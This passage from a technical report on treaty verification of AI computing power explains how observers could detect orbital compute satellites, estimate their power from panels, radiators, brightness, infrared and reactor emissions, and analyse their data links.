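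Compute satellites are far larger than these limits. SpaceX's first design, AI1, has a span of 70 metres, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). The letter to the FCC gives a total area of 800 square metres, about 100,000 times the cross-sectional area of a ball 10 centimetres across. Radar cross-section is not exactly proportional to area, because a flat panel can reflect most of a pulse away from the radar. But the angle changes throughout each pass, and several radars would view the satellite from different directions.

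SpaceX aims to dim its satellites to magnitude 7 for the sake of astronomers, on a scale where lower numbers are brighter and five steps are a factor of 100. The company describes this as barely visible even in the darkest skies, and it is testing shades and ways of tilting the panels and radiators. An amateur telescope that reaches magnitude 12 can record stars 100 times fainter than that. A satellite's motion smears its light and reduces this margin somewhat, but a professional instrument can still easily detect a satellite at magnitude 7.

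### What amateurs have found, and what they have missed

Amateurs with binoculars, cameras and radio receivers have tracked secret satellites for decades. In December 2023 the US Space Force launched its X-37B spaceplane into an undisclosed orbit. About six weeks later Tomi Simola, an amateur in Finland, found it on a long elliptical path that reached almost 39,000 kilometres from the Earth. If a hobbyist can do this, another government with radars can find a satellite with a 70-metre span.

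The best-documented attempt to make a satellite hard to see is an American programme reportedly called Misty. The space shuttle *Atlantis* released the first satellite in 1990. Amateurs observed it within days, lost it after it changed orbit, and found what they concluded was the same satellite later that year. A second satellite followed in 1999. Amateurs tracked an object from that launch, but the pressure of sunlight affected it as if it were very light for its size, so they suspect it was a decoy or debris. Nobody outside government has publicly reported finding the second satellite itself.

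The second Misty shows that a single satellite may escape amateur observers, although nobody has disclosed whether Russian or Chinese radars found it. A compute satellite would be much harder to hide. Its solar panels must face the Sun, and infrared telescopes can detect the heat from its radiators, as SpaceX acknowledges. Thousands of satellites would also need many launches, and early-warning satellites would record all of them.

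A satellite's function can stay secret for much longer than its orbit. In 2009 the United States launched a satellite called PAN without naming the agency that owned it. Amateurs tracked it in geostationary orbit as it moved repeatedly from one commercial communications satellite to another. They suspected it was eavesdropping, but this was confirmed only in 2016, when The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden. PAN's movements hinted at its function because it parked beside its targets, whereas a compute satellite has no reason to go near any particular object.

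### Launch mass as an upper bound

Even an observer who can't identify a single satellite can limit how much computing a state has in orbit. Everything there arrived on a rocket, and each type of rocket can lift only so much. If M is the total mass the state could have launched and s is the power that a compute satellite provides per kilogram, the most power available for computing is

P_max = M × s

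Published values of s differ. AI1 supplies its computers with 120 kW continuously and 150 kW at peak, and TechSpot gives the ratio as roughly 70 kW per ton, which implies a satellite of about two tons. The letter to the FCC gives the mass as 3,000 kilograms, which implies only 40 watts of continuous power per kilogram. The letter predates the announcement of AI1 by ten days, and its figure may include a margin. Google's 2025 design paper for Suncatcher uses an existing satellite, Starlink's V2 Mini, as a reference. The V2 Mini weighs 575 kilograms and generates about 28 kW, or 49 watts per kilogram.

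Launching 1 gigawatt (GW) of compute satellites would take 143 to 250 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes, which is SpaceX's goal for its reusable Starship.

| Source of the estimate | Power per kilogram | Mass for 1 GW | Launches of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI1's continuous power and the mass in the FCC letter | 40 W | 25,000 t | 250 |
| Starlink V2 Mini, in Google's paper | 49 W | 20,500 t | 205 |
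| SpaceX's ratio for AI1 | 70 W | 14,300 t | 143 |

Reaching 1 GW would also require about 8,300 satellites of 120 kW each. A cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 150 MW would need 1,250 satellites and 22 to 38 Starship launches. Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, lifts about 17 tonnes when its booster is recovered, so launching the same cluster would take 126 to 221 flights, compared with the roughly 165 it made in 2025.

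To set an upper bound on computing power in orbit, an observer should use the highest plausible power per kilogram. China, for example, made roughly 90 orbital launches in 2025. If every rocket had carried 10 tonnes of compute satellites and nothing else, at 70 watts per kilogram, the satellites could have powered 63 MW of computing, or 42,000 to 63,000 H100s. The true figure must be far lower, because most of those rockets carried satellites with other well-known purposes, whose mass an analyst could subtract.

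This bound has an advantage over estimates for data centres on land or at sea. An operator on land can replace old chips with better ones without changing the outside of the building. To upgrade a satellite, the operator would have to launch a new one or send a spacecraft to service it, and other states would notice either. But the bound loosens as engineers build lighter panels and radiators, so analysts would need to update s for each new generation of satellites.

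### Communications satellite or computer?

SpaceX has good reasons to make its compute and communications satellites alike. TechSpot reports that its AI1 compute satellite uses solar arrays and thermal management from Starlink V3, the next generation of the company's internet satellites. The two constellations will also exchange data by laser. Both will be in low orbit, and SpaceX will manoeuvre them in similar ways, so their radar tracks may look the same.

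A satellite's orbit helps only a little in identifying it as a compute satellite. In SpaceX's plan, half of the maximum number of satellites are in groups at inclinations near 30 degrees. These satellites will spend up to about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, much as communications satellites do. Even a sun-synchronous orbit in constant sunlight is weak evidence, because radar-imaging satellites use such orbits too.

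Detailed images are more useful. Some ground-based radars can image a satellite's outline, and some commercial satellites photograph other satellites as they pass. A SpaceX engineer described AI1 as simpler than a Starlink satellite because it doesn't need the large antennas that Starlink uses to serve customers. An image showing big solar arrays and radiators but no large antenna would therefore suggest a compute satellite.

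A state could obscure a satellite's function by putting AI chips and communications equipment on the same satellite. In sunlight, 5,000 satellites like the V2 Mini generate about 140 MW, nearly enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Most of the power on a communications satellite goes to the radio equipment, and an outside observer could not easily tell if some of it went to AI chips instead. China's Three-Body satellites are already hard to classify by function, since their operators describe processing other satellites' images as one of their purposes.

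### Which satellites form one cluster

The boundaries of a compute cluster are harder to identify in orbit than on land, where walls usually mark the edge of a data centre. One orbital cluster can consist of thousands of separate satellites, and satellites that work on different tasks can fly side by side.

Google's Suncatcher satellites would be relatively easy to find and track. The published design places 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, 650 kilometres above the Earth, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. They would fly this close together because Google wants the laser links between them to be as fast as the links inside a data centre, and a laser beam spreads with distance.

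Satellites don't stay this close by accident. A higher orbit takes longer, so two satellites at slightly different average altitudes drift apart. By Kepler's third law, if the altitudes differ by Δa, the distance between the satellites changes on every orbit by

drift = 3π Δa

Two satellites whose average altitudes differ by 1 metre drift apart by 9.4 metres per orbit. At 650 kilometres a satellite completes nearly 15 orbits a day, so the gap grows by about 140 metres a day, or more than 4 kilometres in a month. For the satellites to drift less than a kilometre in a month, their average altitudes must agree to within about 24 centimetres. An observer who found 81 satellites still together after a month could therefore be confident that one operator was holding them in formation.

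Manoeuvres would strengthen the case that the satellites were computing. If debris threatened a tight formation, the satellites would have to move together, or one would have to leave and return precisely to its place. Formation flying alone would not prove that they were computing, because some scientific and radar missions also need it, though few of those would need 81 spacecraft.

Tracking the individual satellites would be harder. Orbits in the public catalogue are often wrong by about a kilometre, as much as the radius of the whole formation, so satellites could easily be mislabelled in the catalogue. This matters little for estimating the formation's total computing power, which doesn't require telling the satellites apart. If every satellite had AI1's power, the formation would have 9.7 MW, enough for about 6,500 to 9,700 H100s.

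SpaceX's constellation would be much harder to divide into clusters. In its lowest sun-synchronous group, SpaceX plans up to 4,999 satellites in each orbital plane. Spread evenly around an orbit 43,600 kilometres in circumference, they would be 8.7 kilometres apart. A cluster of 1,250 working on one task would fill a quarter of the ring, but nothing visible would mark its ends, because the neighbouring satellites would have the same spacing and make the same kinds of manoeuvres. The operator could also change the cluster's membership by software within seconds.

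Links across such distances are slower than cables in a building, and light would need at least 36 milliseconds to travel from one end of that cluster to the other. Training one model across the whole arc in the usual way, with constant exchanges between all the chips, would therefore be inefficient. Methods that exchange results less often might still work, so analysts can't use distance alone to determine where a cluster ends.

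How much the boundary between clusters matters depends on the treaty's limit. It hardly matters under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose, because a single 120 kW satellite could run roughly 80 to 120 H100s. Under a limit of 50,000 chips, the same ring of satellites could be one large violation or dozens of lawful clusters, and tracking data could not show which.

### A million more objects to track

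Surveillance networks tracked about 40,000 objects in 2025, according to the European Space Agency. A full Starmind constellation would multiply that number by about 25. At SpaceX's altitudes, 4 to 7 per cent of the satellites would be above the horizon of a typical radar station at any moment. That could be more than the total number of objects tracked worldwide today.

Manoeuvres would add to the load. If each satellite made 40 a year, the constellation would make about 110,000 a day. Trackers would also find it harder to tell neighbouring satellites apart. In the ring of 4,999, a satellite would pass a fixed point every 1.15 seconds. A change of 100 metres in altitude would move a satellite one place along the ring after about nine orbits, or 15 hours. If radar missed it for a day, trackers could then mistake it for its neighbour.

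Honest data from the operator would solve most of the problem of finding and tracking compute satellites. SpaceX says it will share positions for its compute satellites as it does for Starlink, and draft FCC rules would require satellite operators to share data for space surveillance. According to Newsweek, SpaceX's authorisation requires it to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation. A foreign government could check these figures with its own radars by counting the satellites that pass through a fixed beam, without identifying each one.

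Finding undeclared satellites among a million declared ones would require more accurate matching. An analyst would compare every radar track with the published positions and investigate those that didn't match. If only 0.1 per cent of the declared satellites failed to match, because of late data or recent manoeuvres, there would be about 1,000 unmatched tracks. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would add another 1,250. The analyst could separate the two groups by following the unmatched tracks for several days, since only the undeclared satellites should remain unmatched as new data arrive.

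Launch counts would also put a looser limit on how much compute could be hidden in orbit. A million satellites of 3 tonnes each would need 30,000 Starship launches, or more than 2,000 a year until 2040. The 38 launches needed for the hidden cluster would be less than 2 per cent of one year's total, so an inspector would need to know quite precisely what the other rockets had carried.

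## Estimating computing capacity from solar panels, radiators and heat

Observers can use radar and telescopes to count the satellites in an orbital cluster, but they can estimate its computing capacity only if they know how much power each satellite supplies. SpaceX publishes that figure for its first design. For an undeclared satellite, observers would have to estimate it from the size of the solar panels and radiators, which each limit how much power the computers can use.

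### The two areas

The area of solar panel that a satellite needs is

A = P / (η × 1,361)

- A is the panel area, in square metres
- P is the electrical power, in watts
- η is the efficiency, the share of sunlight that the panels turn into electricity
- 1,361 is the power of sunlight near the Earth, in watts per square metre.

At 25 per cent efficiency, a square metre of solar panel yields 340 watts, so a megawatt requires about 2,900 square metres. This assumes that the panels face the Sun and never enter the Earth's shadow. A satellite that spends a third of each orbit in shadow also has to charge batteries, so it needs at least 50 per cent more area. An observer can correct for this by tracking the satellite's orbit with radar.

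Radiators obey a different law. Any warm surface emits infrared light, and the amount rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

A = P / (ε σ T⁴ − q)

- A is the emitting area, in square metres, counting both faces of a flat panel
- P is the heat to be shed, in watts
- ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter and about 0.9 for a good radiator
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power
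- T is the temperature in kelvin
- q is the heat that each square metre absorbs from the Earth and the Sun, in watts.

If q is ignored, one face at 300 K (27 °C) emits 413 watts per square metre, so a panel that radiates from both faces needs about 1,200 square metres per megawatt. At 350 K (77 °C), it needs 650.

| Component | Assumption | Power per m² of panel | Panel area for 1 MW | Panel area for 150 MW |
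|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 18% efficient | 245 W | 4,100 m² | 0.61 km² |
| Solar panel | 25% efficient | 340 W | 2,900 m² | 0.44 km² |
| Solar panel | 31% efficient | 422 W | 2,400 m² | 0.36 km² |
| Two-sided radiator | 300 K | 827 W | 1,200 m² | 0.18 km² |
| Two-sided radiator | 350 K | 1,530 W | 650 m² | 0.10 km² |

The last column is for a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Even with the best cells, its solar panels would cover about 50 football pitches.

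Absorbed heat usually makes a small difference. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, calculate that the Earth's infrared light adds 34 watts per square metre to a surface facing away from the Sun in a sun-synchronous orbit at 600 kilometres. That would raise the radiator area needed at 300 K by about 9 per cent. Direct sunlight would matter more, because a white radiator that reflects 90 per cent of it still absorbs 136 watts per square metre when facing the Sun. Designers therefore try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun.

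### How large the error can be

Cell efficiency is the main unknown in estimating computing capacity from solar panels. Gaalema and colleagues list 31 per cent for the newest panels on the International Space Station and estimate 18 per cent for the silicon cells of Starlink V3. An array of 600 square metres would produce 147 kW at 18 per cent efficiency and 253 kW at 31 per cent.

The published figures for SpaceX's AI1 vary almost as widely. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that its panels would supply 150 kW at 250 watts per square metre, which implies an area of 600 square metres. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk put the output above 250 kW in October, while the span had grown from 70 metres to just over 75. If the panels had kept the same proportions, their area would have increased by about 15 per cent. An observer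 who assumed the same cells would have estimated 172 kW, well short of Musk's figure.

For radiators, the main unknown is temperature. Because emission depends on its fourth power, a radiator at 350 K sheds 1.85 times as much heat as one at 300 K. If the errors are small and independent, they combine as

solar panels: δP/P = √[(δA/A)² + (δη/η)²]

radiators: δP/P = √[(δA/A)² + (4 δT/T)²]

where δ marks the uncertainty in each quantity. Suppose that an observer knows both areas to 10 per cent, the efficiency to 20 per cent and the radiator temperature only as 325 K, give or take 25. The solar estimate is then uncertain by 22 per cent and the radiator estimate by 32 per cent. Measuring the temperature to within 5 K would cut the second figure to 12 per cent, making the radiators the better guide.

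A satellite's continuous computing load is limited by both the power its solar panels collect and the heat its radiators can emit, so the observer should calculate both limits and use the lower. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* gives AI1 up to 110 square metres of radiators. If that is the area of one side of a panel that radiates from both, it can shed 91 kW at 300 K and 168 kW at 350 K. The solar range of 147 to 253 kW overlaps with this only between 147 and 168 kW. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists a peak computing load of 150 kW, which is within the overlap. This is a favourable test because SpaceX supplied the areas, so no telescope had to measure them.

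The two estimates can agree and both be too high. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that a satellite delivering 1 MW to its computers needs 5,640 square metres of solar panel and 2,500 of radiator. The design allows for ageing cells, battery charging and power for the rest of the spacecraft. The simple formula would give 1.9 MW for these panels at 25 per cent efficiency, and the radiators would suggest about 2.1 MW at 300 K if both sides of the stated area radiate. Both estimates would be roughly twice the true computing power, though they would still be valid upper bounds.

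Older spacecraft are a poor guide to the ratio of radiator area to power. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, the International Space Station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kW over 422 square metres, or 166 watts per square metre. At that ratio, AI1's radiators would shed only 18 kW. The station's coolant is much colder than a computer's needs to be, which explains part of the gap. SpaceX's ratio may also change, since the company told the FCC that it plans different versions of its hardware for different orbits.

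Robots could also raise a cluster's computing capacity by fitting newer chips without changing the panels or radiators. In Turyshev (2026), *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, robots service a 1 MW cluster of ten active satellites, which together hold 200 replaceable 5 kW computer cartridges. The plan involves 323 to 349 scheduled replacements and 5 to 9 tonnes of cargo a year.

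### Area from brightness

The cheapest way to estimate a satellite's size is to measure how much sunlight it reflects. For two satellites of the same shape and material at the same distance, the difference in magnitude is

m₂ − m₁ = −2.5 log₁₀(A₂ / A₁)

Doubling the area makes the satellite 0.75 magnitudes brighter.

Geoffrey Marcy uses this relation in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* to predict how a 5 GW facility would look from the ground. At 25 per cent efficiency, it would need 15 square kilometres of panels, about 140,000 times the 105 square metres on a current Starlink satellite. Starlinks appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5, and the facility would be about 13 magnitudes brighter, at −7 to −5.5, which is brighter than Venus. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, it would span 0.42 degrees, nearly the width of the Moon.

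A small telescope could photograph the outline of an object like that, so nobody would need its brightness to estimate its size. SpaceX would instead divide 5 GW among about 42,000 satellites of AI1's average power, each of which would appear as a point of light in an ordinary telescope. Reversing the same scaling to estimate a satellite's area from its brightness is unreliable. The range of 1.5 magnitudes among similar Starlinks is a factor of four in brightness, and therefore in estimated area. Marcy also notes that solar panels face the Sun and reflect only 5 to 20 per cent of its light. Much of the light that reaches the ground comes from struts, joints and the body of the spacecraft, which have no fixed relation to the panel area.

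*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of observations by a survey telescope in Chile, with 998,240 compute satellites in orbit at altitudes of 686 to 1,002 kilometres. For each exposure, the software calculated every satellite's position, checked whether it was in sunlight, and worked out separately how much light its body, solar array and radiator reflected towards the telescope.

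Each simulated satellite had a power of 400 kW and a solar array of 1,679 square metres, scaled from a reference of 104.96 square metres for 25 kW. It also had a white radiator with two faces of 110 square metres each. Most satellites appeared near magnitude 6 from ordinary scattered light. When a flat panel reflected the Sun straight at the telescope, the satellite flared to between magnitude 2 and 4, and a few flares were brighter. About 84 per cent of the streaks were brighter than magnitude 7, the limit astronomers recommend.

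The two methods give quite different brightnesses for the same satellite. By Marcy's scaling, an array 16 times the size of a Starlink's should be 3 magnitudes brighter, at about magnitude 3 to 4.5. Jangid and colleagues calculate magnitude 6 under ordinary conditions, which is 4 to 16 times less light. Their satellites are higher than most Starlinks, which accounts for a factor of perhaps 1.6 to 3.3. The rest must come from assumptions about how the surfaces reflect light and which way they point. An observer would also have to assume these properties to calculate a real satellite's area from its measured brightness.

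Repeated measurements would narrow the range. The simulated telescope recorded about 9 million sunlit streaks brighter than magnitude 12.5 in a year, an average of nine per satellite. Each streak showed the satellite from a different angle, and flares can be used to work out which way a panel points. With enough observations, an observer could fit a model of the satellite's shape. But brightness depends on area multiplied by reflectivity, and the measurements can't easily separate the two. If SpaceX dims a satellite from magnitude 6 to its goal of 7, an observer unaware of the change would underestimate the area by a factor of 2.5. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC ruled effects on astronomy outside its jurisdiction, so the goal appears to be voluntary.

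Brightness is therefore more useful for comparing satellites than for estimating the size of one in isolation. A satellite that was consistently 0.75 magnitudes brighter than the others in a uniform constellation, under the same conditions, would merit closer examination.

### A radiator too small for its satellite

The radiator formula reveals a problem in the simulated satellite. To shed 400 kW from two faces of 110 square metres, each square metre must emit 1,818 watts. With an emissivity of 0.9, that requires

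T = [1,818 / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)]^(1/4) ≈ 435 K

or about 161 °C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin processors can run at full speed only with coolant at 60 °C or below. A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but even an ideal one would add about 30 per cent to the power demand.

SpaceX's published designs are much easier to reconcile with the formula. The earliest, from March 2026, is described in isstracker.pl's *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*. It would supply 100 kW, have a radiator of about 100 square metres and, judging by an illustration, be more than 170 metres long. The table is based on the assumption that each radiator emits from both faces and absorbs nothing.

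| Design | Power | Radiator panel | Temperature required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, March 2026 | 100 kW | 100 m² | 315 K (41 °C) |
| AI1, average load | 120 kW | 110 m² | 322 K (48 °C) |
| AI1, peak load | 150 kW | 110 m² | 340 K (67 °C) |
| AI1 at the October figure, same radiator | 250 kW | 110 m² | 386 K (113 °C) |
| Rubin simulation | 400 kW | 110 m² | 435 K (161 °C) |

Jangid and colleagues seem to have combined AI1's radiator with the power of a much larger satellite. If the power is right, a radiator at AI1's peak temperature should have an area of nearly 300 square metres, and the satellites would be brighter than the simulation predicts. If the radiator is right, the solar array is almost three times too large, and its light should be about 1.1 magnitudes fainter. The paper's conclusion that a million such satellites would harm astronomy probably holds under either correction,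 but anyone using the model to size a satellite could overestimate its power by a factor of three.

The same check works on claims about real satellites. The October figure of 250 kW is hard to reconcile with 110 square metres of radiator unless it is a brief peak or includes power that does not reach the computers. Jin also reports an average load of 160 to 210 kW, which would require the radiators to run at 346 to 370 K. SpaceX has probably enlarged the radiators, or the reported loads are too high. A photograph of the finished satellite would help settle which.

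### Radar images and photographs from orbit

An imaging radar can measure a satellite's dimensions directly. It sends pulses that cover a wide range of frequencies, which lets it separate the echoes of parts at slightly different distances. The finest detail it can distinguish along the line of sight is

range resolution = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. A bandwidth of 2 gigahertz gives 7.5 centimetres. Across the line of sight, the radar relies on the satellite's apparent rotation as it passes overhead. One side moves towards the radar relative to the other, which shifts the frequency of its echo, and a computer turns these shifts into positions. The resolution in this direction is

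cross-range resolution = λ / 2Δθ

where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the angle through which the satellite appears to turn, in radians. At a wavelength of 1.8 centimetres, a turn of 10 degrees gives about 5 centimetres.

Germany's TIRA radar near Bonn makes images of this kind. In 2018 it imaged the Chinese space station Tiangong-1 before it fell back to Earth, and the solar panels were clearly recognisable. A 10-centimetre error in measuring a 70-metre satellite is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the efficiency of its solar cells.

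Radar images show the satellite projected onto a plane that depends on the satellite's rotation, so the observer has to know which way it was facing to calculate the true area. A smooth panel may also appear only as an outline. Radar doesn't readily distinguish a solar panel from a radiator of the same shape, which matters because a square metre of radiator can represent four times as much power as a square metre of solar panel.

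Photographs can make that distinction, because solar cells are dark and radiators are usually white or silvered. Other satellites can take them from much closer than any telescope on the ground and without the blurring of the atmosphere. The finest detail a camera can record is about

r = 1.22 λ d / D

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance and D the diameter of the mirror. WorldView-3, an American commercial satellite, has a mirror 1.1 metres across. At a distance of 100 kilometres it could in principle distinguish details of 6 centimetres in visible light. The Australian company HEO already sells pictures that satellites have taken of other satellites.

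Photographing one satellite from another is difficult because they can pass each other so quickly. In crossing orbits their relative speed can exceed 10 kilometres a second, and at a distance of 100 kilometres the camera would have to turn by about 6 degrees a second to follow. Passes are slower when the orbits are similar, but the observer may have to wait for one. The speed and the wait hardly matter for a constellation of identical satellites, since a few good pictures would establish the panel and radiator areas for the whole design. A mixed constellation would require a picture of each version, and radar or brightness measurements to count the satellites of each version.

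### Why total heat says little about use

Measuring a satellite's panels and radiators shows how much computing it could support, but not whether its chips are running. Unlike a data centre on Earth, a satellite in sunlight keeps giving off heat when its chips shut down, because its panels still absorb the same energy.

A 600-square-metre solar array that reflects 10 per cent of the sunlight absorbs 735 kW. When the computers draw 150 kW, that energy leaves the panels as electricity, turns into heat in the chips and escapes through the radiators. When the computers are off, the panels deliver no current, so the 150 kW stays in them as heat and they warm up until they radiate it away.

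| | Computers at 150 kW | Computers off |
|---|---|---|
| Heat emitted by the solar panels | 585 kW | 735 kW |
| Heat emitted by the radiators | 150 kW | Almost none |
| Total | 735 kW | 735 kW |
| Temperature of the panels | 313 K (40 °C) | 331 K (58 °C) |
| Temperature of the radiators | 340 K (67 °C) | About 160 K, unless heated |

The temperatures all assume a two-sided radiator of 110 square metres with an emissivity of 0.9. They leave out the small amount of heat from the Earth, except in the last entry, where nothing else warms the radiators. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calls the infrared emission of an orbital data centre dominant and puts it at 100 kW. That figure appears to count only the heat from the computers. The panels would emit several times as much, and an infrared telescope that saw the satellite as a single point would receive the combined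 emission.

Comparing brightness at two infrared wavelengths could help a little in detecting changes in the computers' load. If the telescope saw the panels and radiators at the same angle, switching the computers off would make the satellite 2 per cent brighter at 10 micrometres and about 20 per cent brighter at 5 micrometres, where hotter surfaces stand out more. But radiators usually stand at right angles to the panels, and how much of each the telescope sees changes throughout a pass. The observer would need an accurate model of the satellite to separate that effect from a change in load.

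Resolving the satellite's parts is more reliable, because the radiator cools so much when the computers stop. The same mirror produces much coarser images in infrared than in visible light, since the wavelength is nearly 20 times as long. The American military's 3.67-metre telescope on Maui can track satellites in low orbit. At 10 micrometres, it could at best distinguish parts 2 metres across on a satellite 600 kilometres overhead, which would be enough to separate a large radiator from the panels. A half-metre mirror on another satellite could do almost as well from 100 kilometres.

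An observer could also estimate the load without resolving the satellite's parts by measuring its infrared light while it is in the Earth's shadow. Thin panels cool quickly without sunlight and would eventually settle at about 200 K. If the computers keep running on batteries, their radiators stay hot and supply most of the satellite's infrared light at 10 micrometres. The method would work for SpaceX's planned satellites near 30 degrees of inclination, but rarely for those in sun-synchronous orbits.

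A hot radiator shows only that the satellite is using electricity. Radio transmitters turn much of their power into heat, so a busy communications satellite could also have warm radiators.

### Panels that radiate from the back

Some designs have no separate radiators to look for. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests building the radiators into the side of the solar panels that faces away from the Sun, which saves structure. Electricity from the cells passes through the chips and returns to the same panel as heat. If heat can flow freely through the panel, its temperature is about the same whether the chips are on or off, so even a perfectly sharp infrared image would not reveal their use.

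Gaalema and colleagues propose a satellite that would be easier to monitor. It is a strip 20 metres wide and 2,200 metres long, made of 16,000 panels with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between. Each 2.9-square-metre panel supplies 1 kW, for a total of 16 MW. An observer who knew the design could estimate the satellite's power quite accurately from its length and width alone.

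The front and back of these panels have different temperatures because a vacuum gap insulates them from each other. The gap is meant to keep the chips cool, since cooler chips use less energy for the same work. At an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, the version with the best cells and nearly ideal insulation is at 87 °C on the front and 22 °C on the back. If the chips stopped, the front would have to shed all the absorbed sunlight as heat and would rise to about 120 °C, while the back would fall far below freezing.

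An infrared telescope could detect this change without resolving the satellite's parts, provided it saw only one face. In a sun-synchronous orbit along the line between day and night, the satellite's front points at the Sun, so a telescope on the night side of the Earth sees the back. Nearly all the heat from that face comes from the chips.

The contrast would be smaller in the cheaper version that the designers favour, which lets about 80 watts per square metre leak from the front, at about 70 °C, to the back, at 35 °C. With the chips off, the back would cool to about −10 °C by a rough heat balance, and would still emit a little over half as much heat as with them on. An observer could probably notice the change in a satellite they had measured many times, but would find a single reading hard to interpret.

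### Reactors and gamma rays

Turyshev's paper on maintenance includes nuclear power among the alternatives to solar panels. A satellite with a reactor would not depend on sunlight, so the panel formula would give no upper limit on its computing capacity. But a working reactor emits gamma rays, and astronomers have accidentally detected them from reactors in orbit.

NASA launched the Solar Maximum Mission in 1980 to study solar flares. According to *Always a Farm Boy* (2018), it carried a sensitive spectrometer for the gamma rays that fast particles produce in the Sun's atmosphere. During the 1980s the spectrometer also detected bursts from Soviet radar satellites that tracked ships at sea. Each satellite was powered by a small reactor that produced about 100 kW of heat and a few kilowatts of electricity. The findings became public in 1988.

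The reactors produced two kinds of signal. When a Soviet satellite passed within several hundred kilometres, the spectrometer detected its gamma rays directly, and the count changed with distance. In other cases, the gamma rays had struck the outer parts of the Soviet satellite and produced positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons. The Earth's magnetic field trapped the positrons and carried them far from their source. When the American satellite flew through them, they annihilated with electrons in its structure and produced gamma rays at a characteristic energy of 511 kiloelectronvolts.

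A reactor for AI would be much larger than the Soviet reactors. At 25 per cent efficiency, 1 MW of electricity requires 4 MW of heat, 40 times the heat output of one Soviet reactor. Gamma rays weaken with the square of the distance, so with similar shielding the direct signal would be detectable from about six times as far away, or a few thousand kilometres. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 600 MW of reactor heat, as much as 6,000 Soviet reactors produced.

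Shielding makes gamma rays a poor measure of a reactor's power. The chips would need protection from radiation, but a shield around the whole reactor would be very heavy, so designers of space reactors usually place one only between the reactor and the equipment. Gamma rays can still escape in other directions, so a detector's reading would depend on its position relative to the shield as well as on the reactor's output. The detector would also have to be in orbit, because the atmosphere absorbs gamma rays before they reach the ground.

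Heat would be a better guide to the reactor's size. Of the 4 MW in this example, 3 MW would leave through the power plant's radiators and 1 MW through the computers' radiators. Power-plant radiators usually run much hotter than those for computers, to save area. At 800 K, a two-sided panel of only about 70 square metres could shed the 3 MW, and it would glow brightly at wavelengths near 4 micrometres. Because the satellite would have no solar panels absorbing hundreds of watts of sunlight per square metre, its total infrared output would rise and fall with the reactor's power. An observer who knew the plant's efficiency could calculate its electrical power from that output. However, the Soviet reactors powered radars, and their gamma rays would not have shown whether they were powering a radar or a computer.

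## What communications traffic reveals

A warm outfall at sea or a hot radiator in orbit shows that a facility is using power, but not what the power is for. A compute facility has to receive tasks and send back results, so other states can look for the data links that carry them.

An outsider may be able to observe that a link exists, how much data it carries, and what the data contain. Encryption reliably protects only the content, because an encrypted message is about as long as the original and takes the same cable or radio channel. Intelligence services have long used traffic analysis, which studies who transmits, when and how much without reading the messages. Volume is harder to establish than existence because many links send filler when they have no data to carry. On such links, an outsider can measure the capacity but not how much of it the owner uses.

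### Submarine fibre

A platform or seabed cluster near the coast will usually have an optical fibre to shore, often in the same bundle as its power cable. Observers can work out the route by tracking cable-laying ships, or from nautical charts, which mark many cables so that ships don't anchor on them. The cable connects to the network on land at a landing station, usually a small building near the beach. A new station that serves no known cable would be worth investigating.

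The volume of traffic is much harder to observe. In the 1970s American submarines recorded Soviet naval messages in the Sea of Okhotsk by placing a device around a copper cable, which leaks a magnetic field. An optical fibre leaks almost no light unless someone bends or cuts it, and tapping one inside another state's territorial sea goes well beyond observing from outside. Knowing the type of cable doesn't help estimate a facility's size either, because one pair of fibres in a modern submarine cable can carry roughly 20 terabits a second (Tbit/s), enough for a small cluster or a very large one.

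### Locating a transmitter at sea

Drifting nodes such as Panthalassa's depend on a satellite link. Other satellites can locate a transmitter at sea without decoding its signal. If two of them receive the same signal, the difference in arrival time shows how much closer the transmitter is to one than to the other:

r₁ − r₂ = c (t₁ − t₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the transmitter to the satellites, t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times, and c is the speed of light. A difference of 1 microsecond means 300 metres. All the points on the sea surface that fit this difference lie on a curve. A third satellite gives a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross.

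The American company HawkEye 360 locates radio transmitters from their signals and sells the positions. A presentation by HawkEye 360 (2019) lists as signal sources satellite phones, ships' radars and very small aperture terminals, the dishes that ships and platforms use for satellite internet. According to the presentation, accuracy depends on the type of signal. A dish is harder to detect than a phone because it concentrates its power on one satellite, so a receiver elsewhere gets only the small part that escapes to the sides.

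Anyone who receives the signal can also measure its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it occupies. This limits how much data it can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

- C is the highest possible data rate, in bits per second
- B is the bandwidth, in hertz
- S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the intended receiver.

A signal 250 megahertz wide with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 can carry at most 1 gigabit per second. Encryption does not change this limit, but the observer has to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio, and the link may be carrying far less than the limit.

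### Ships with their beacons off

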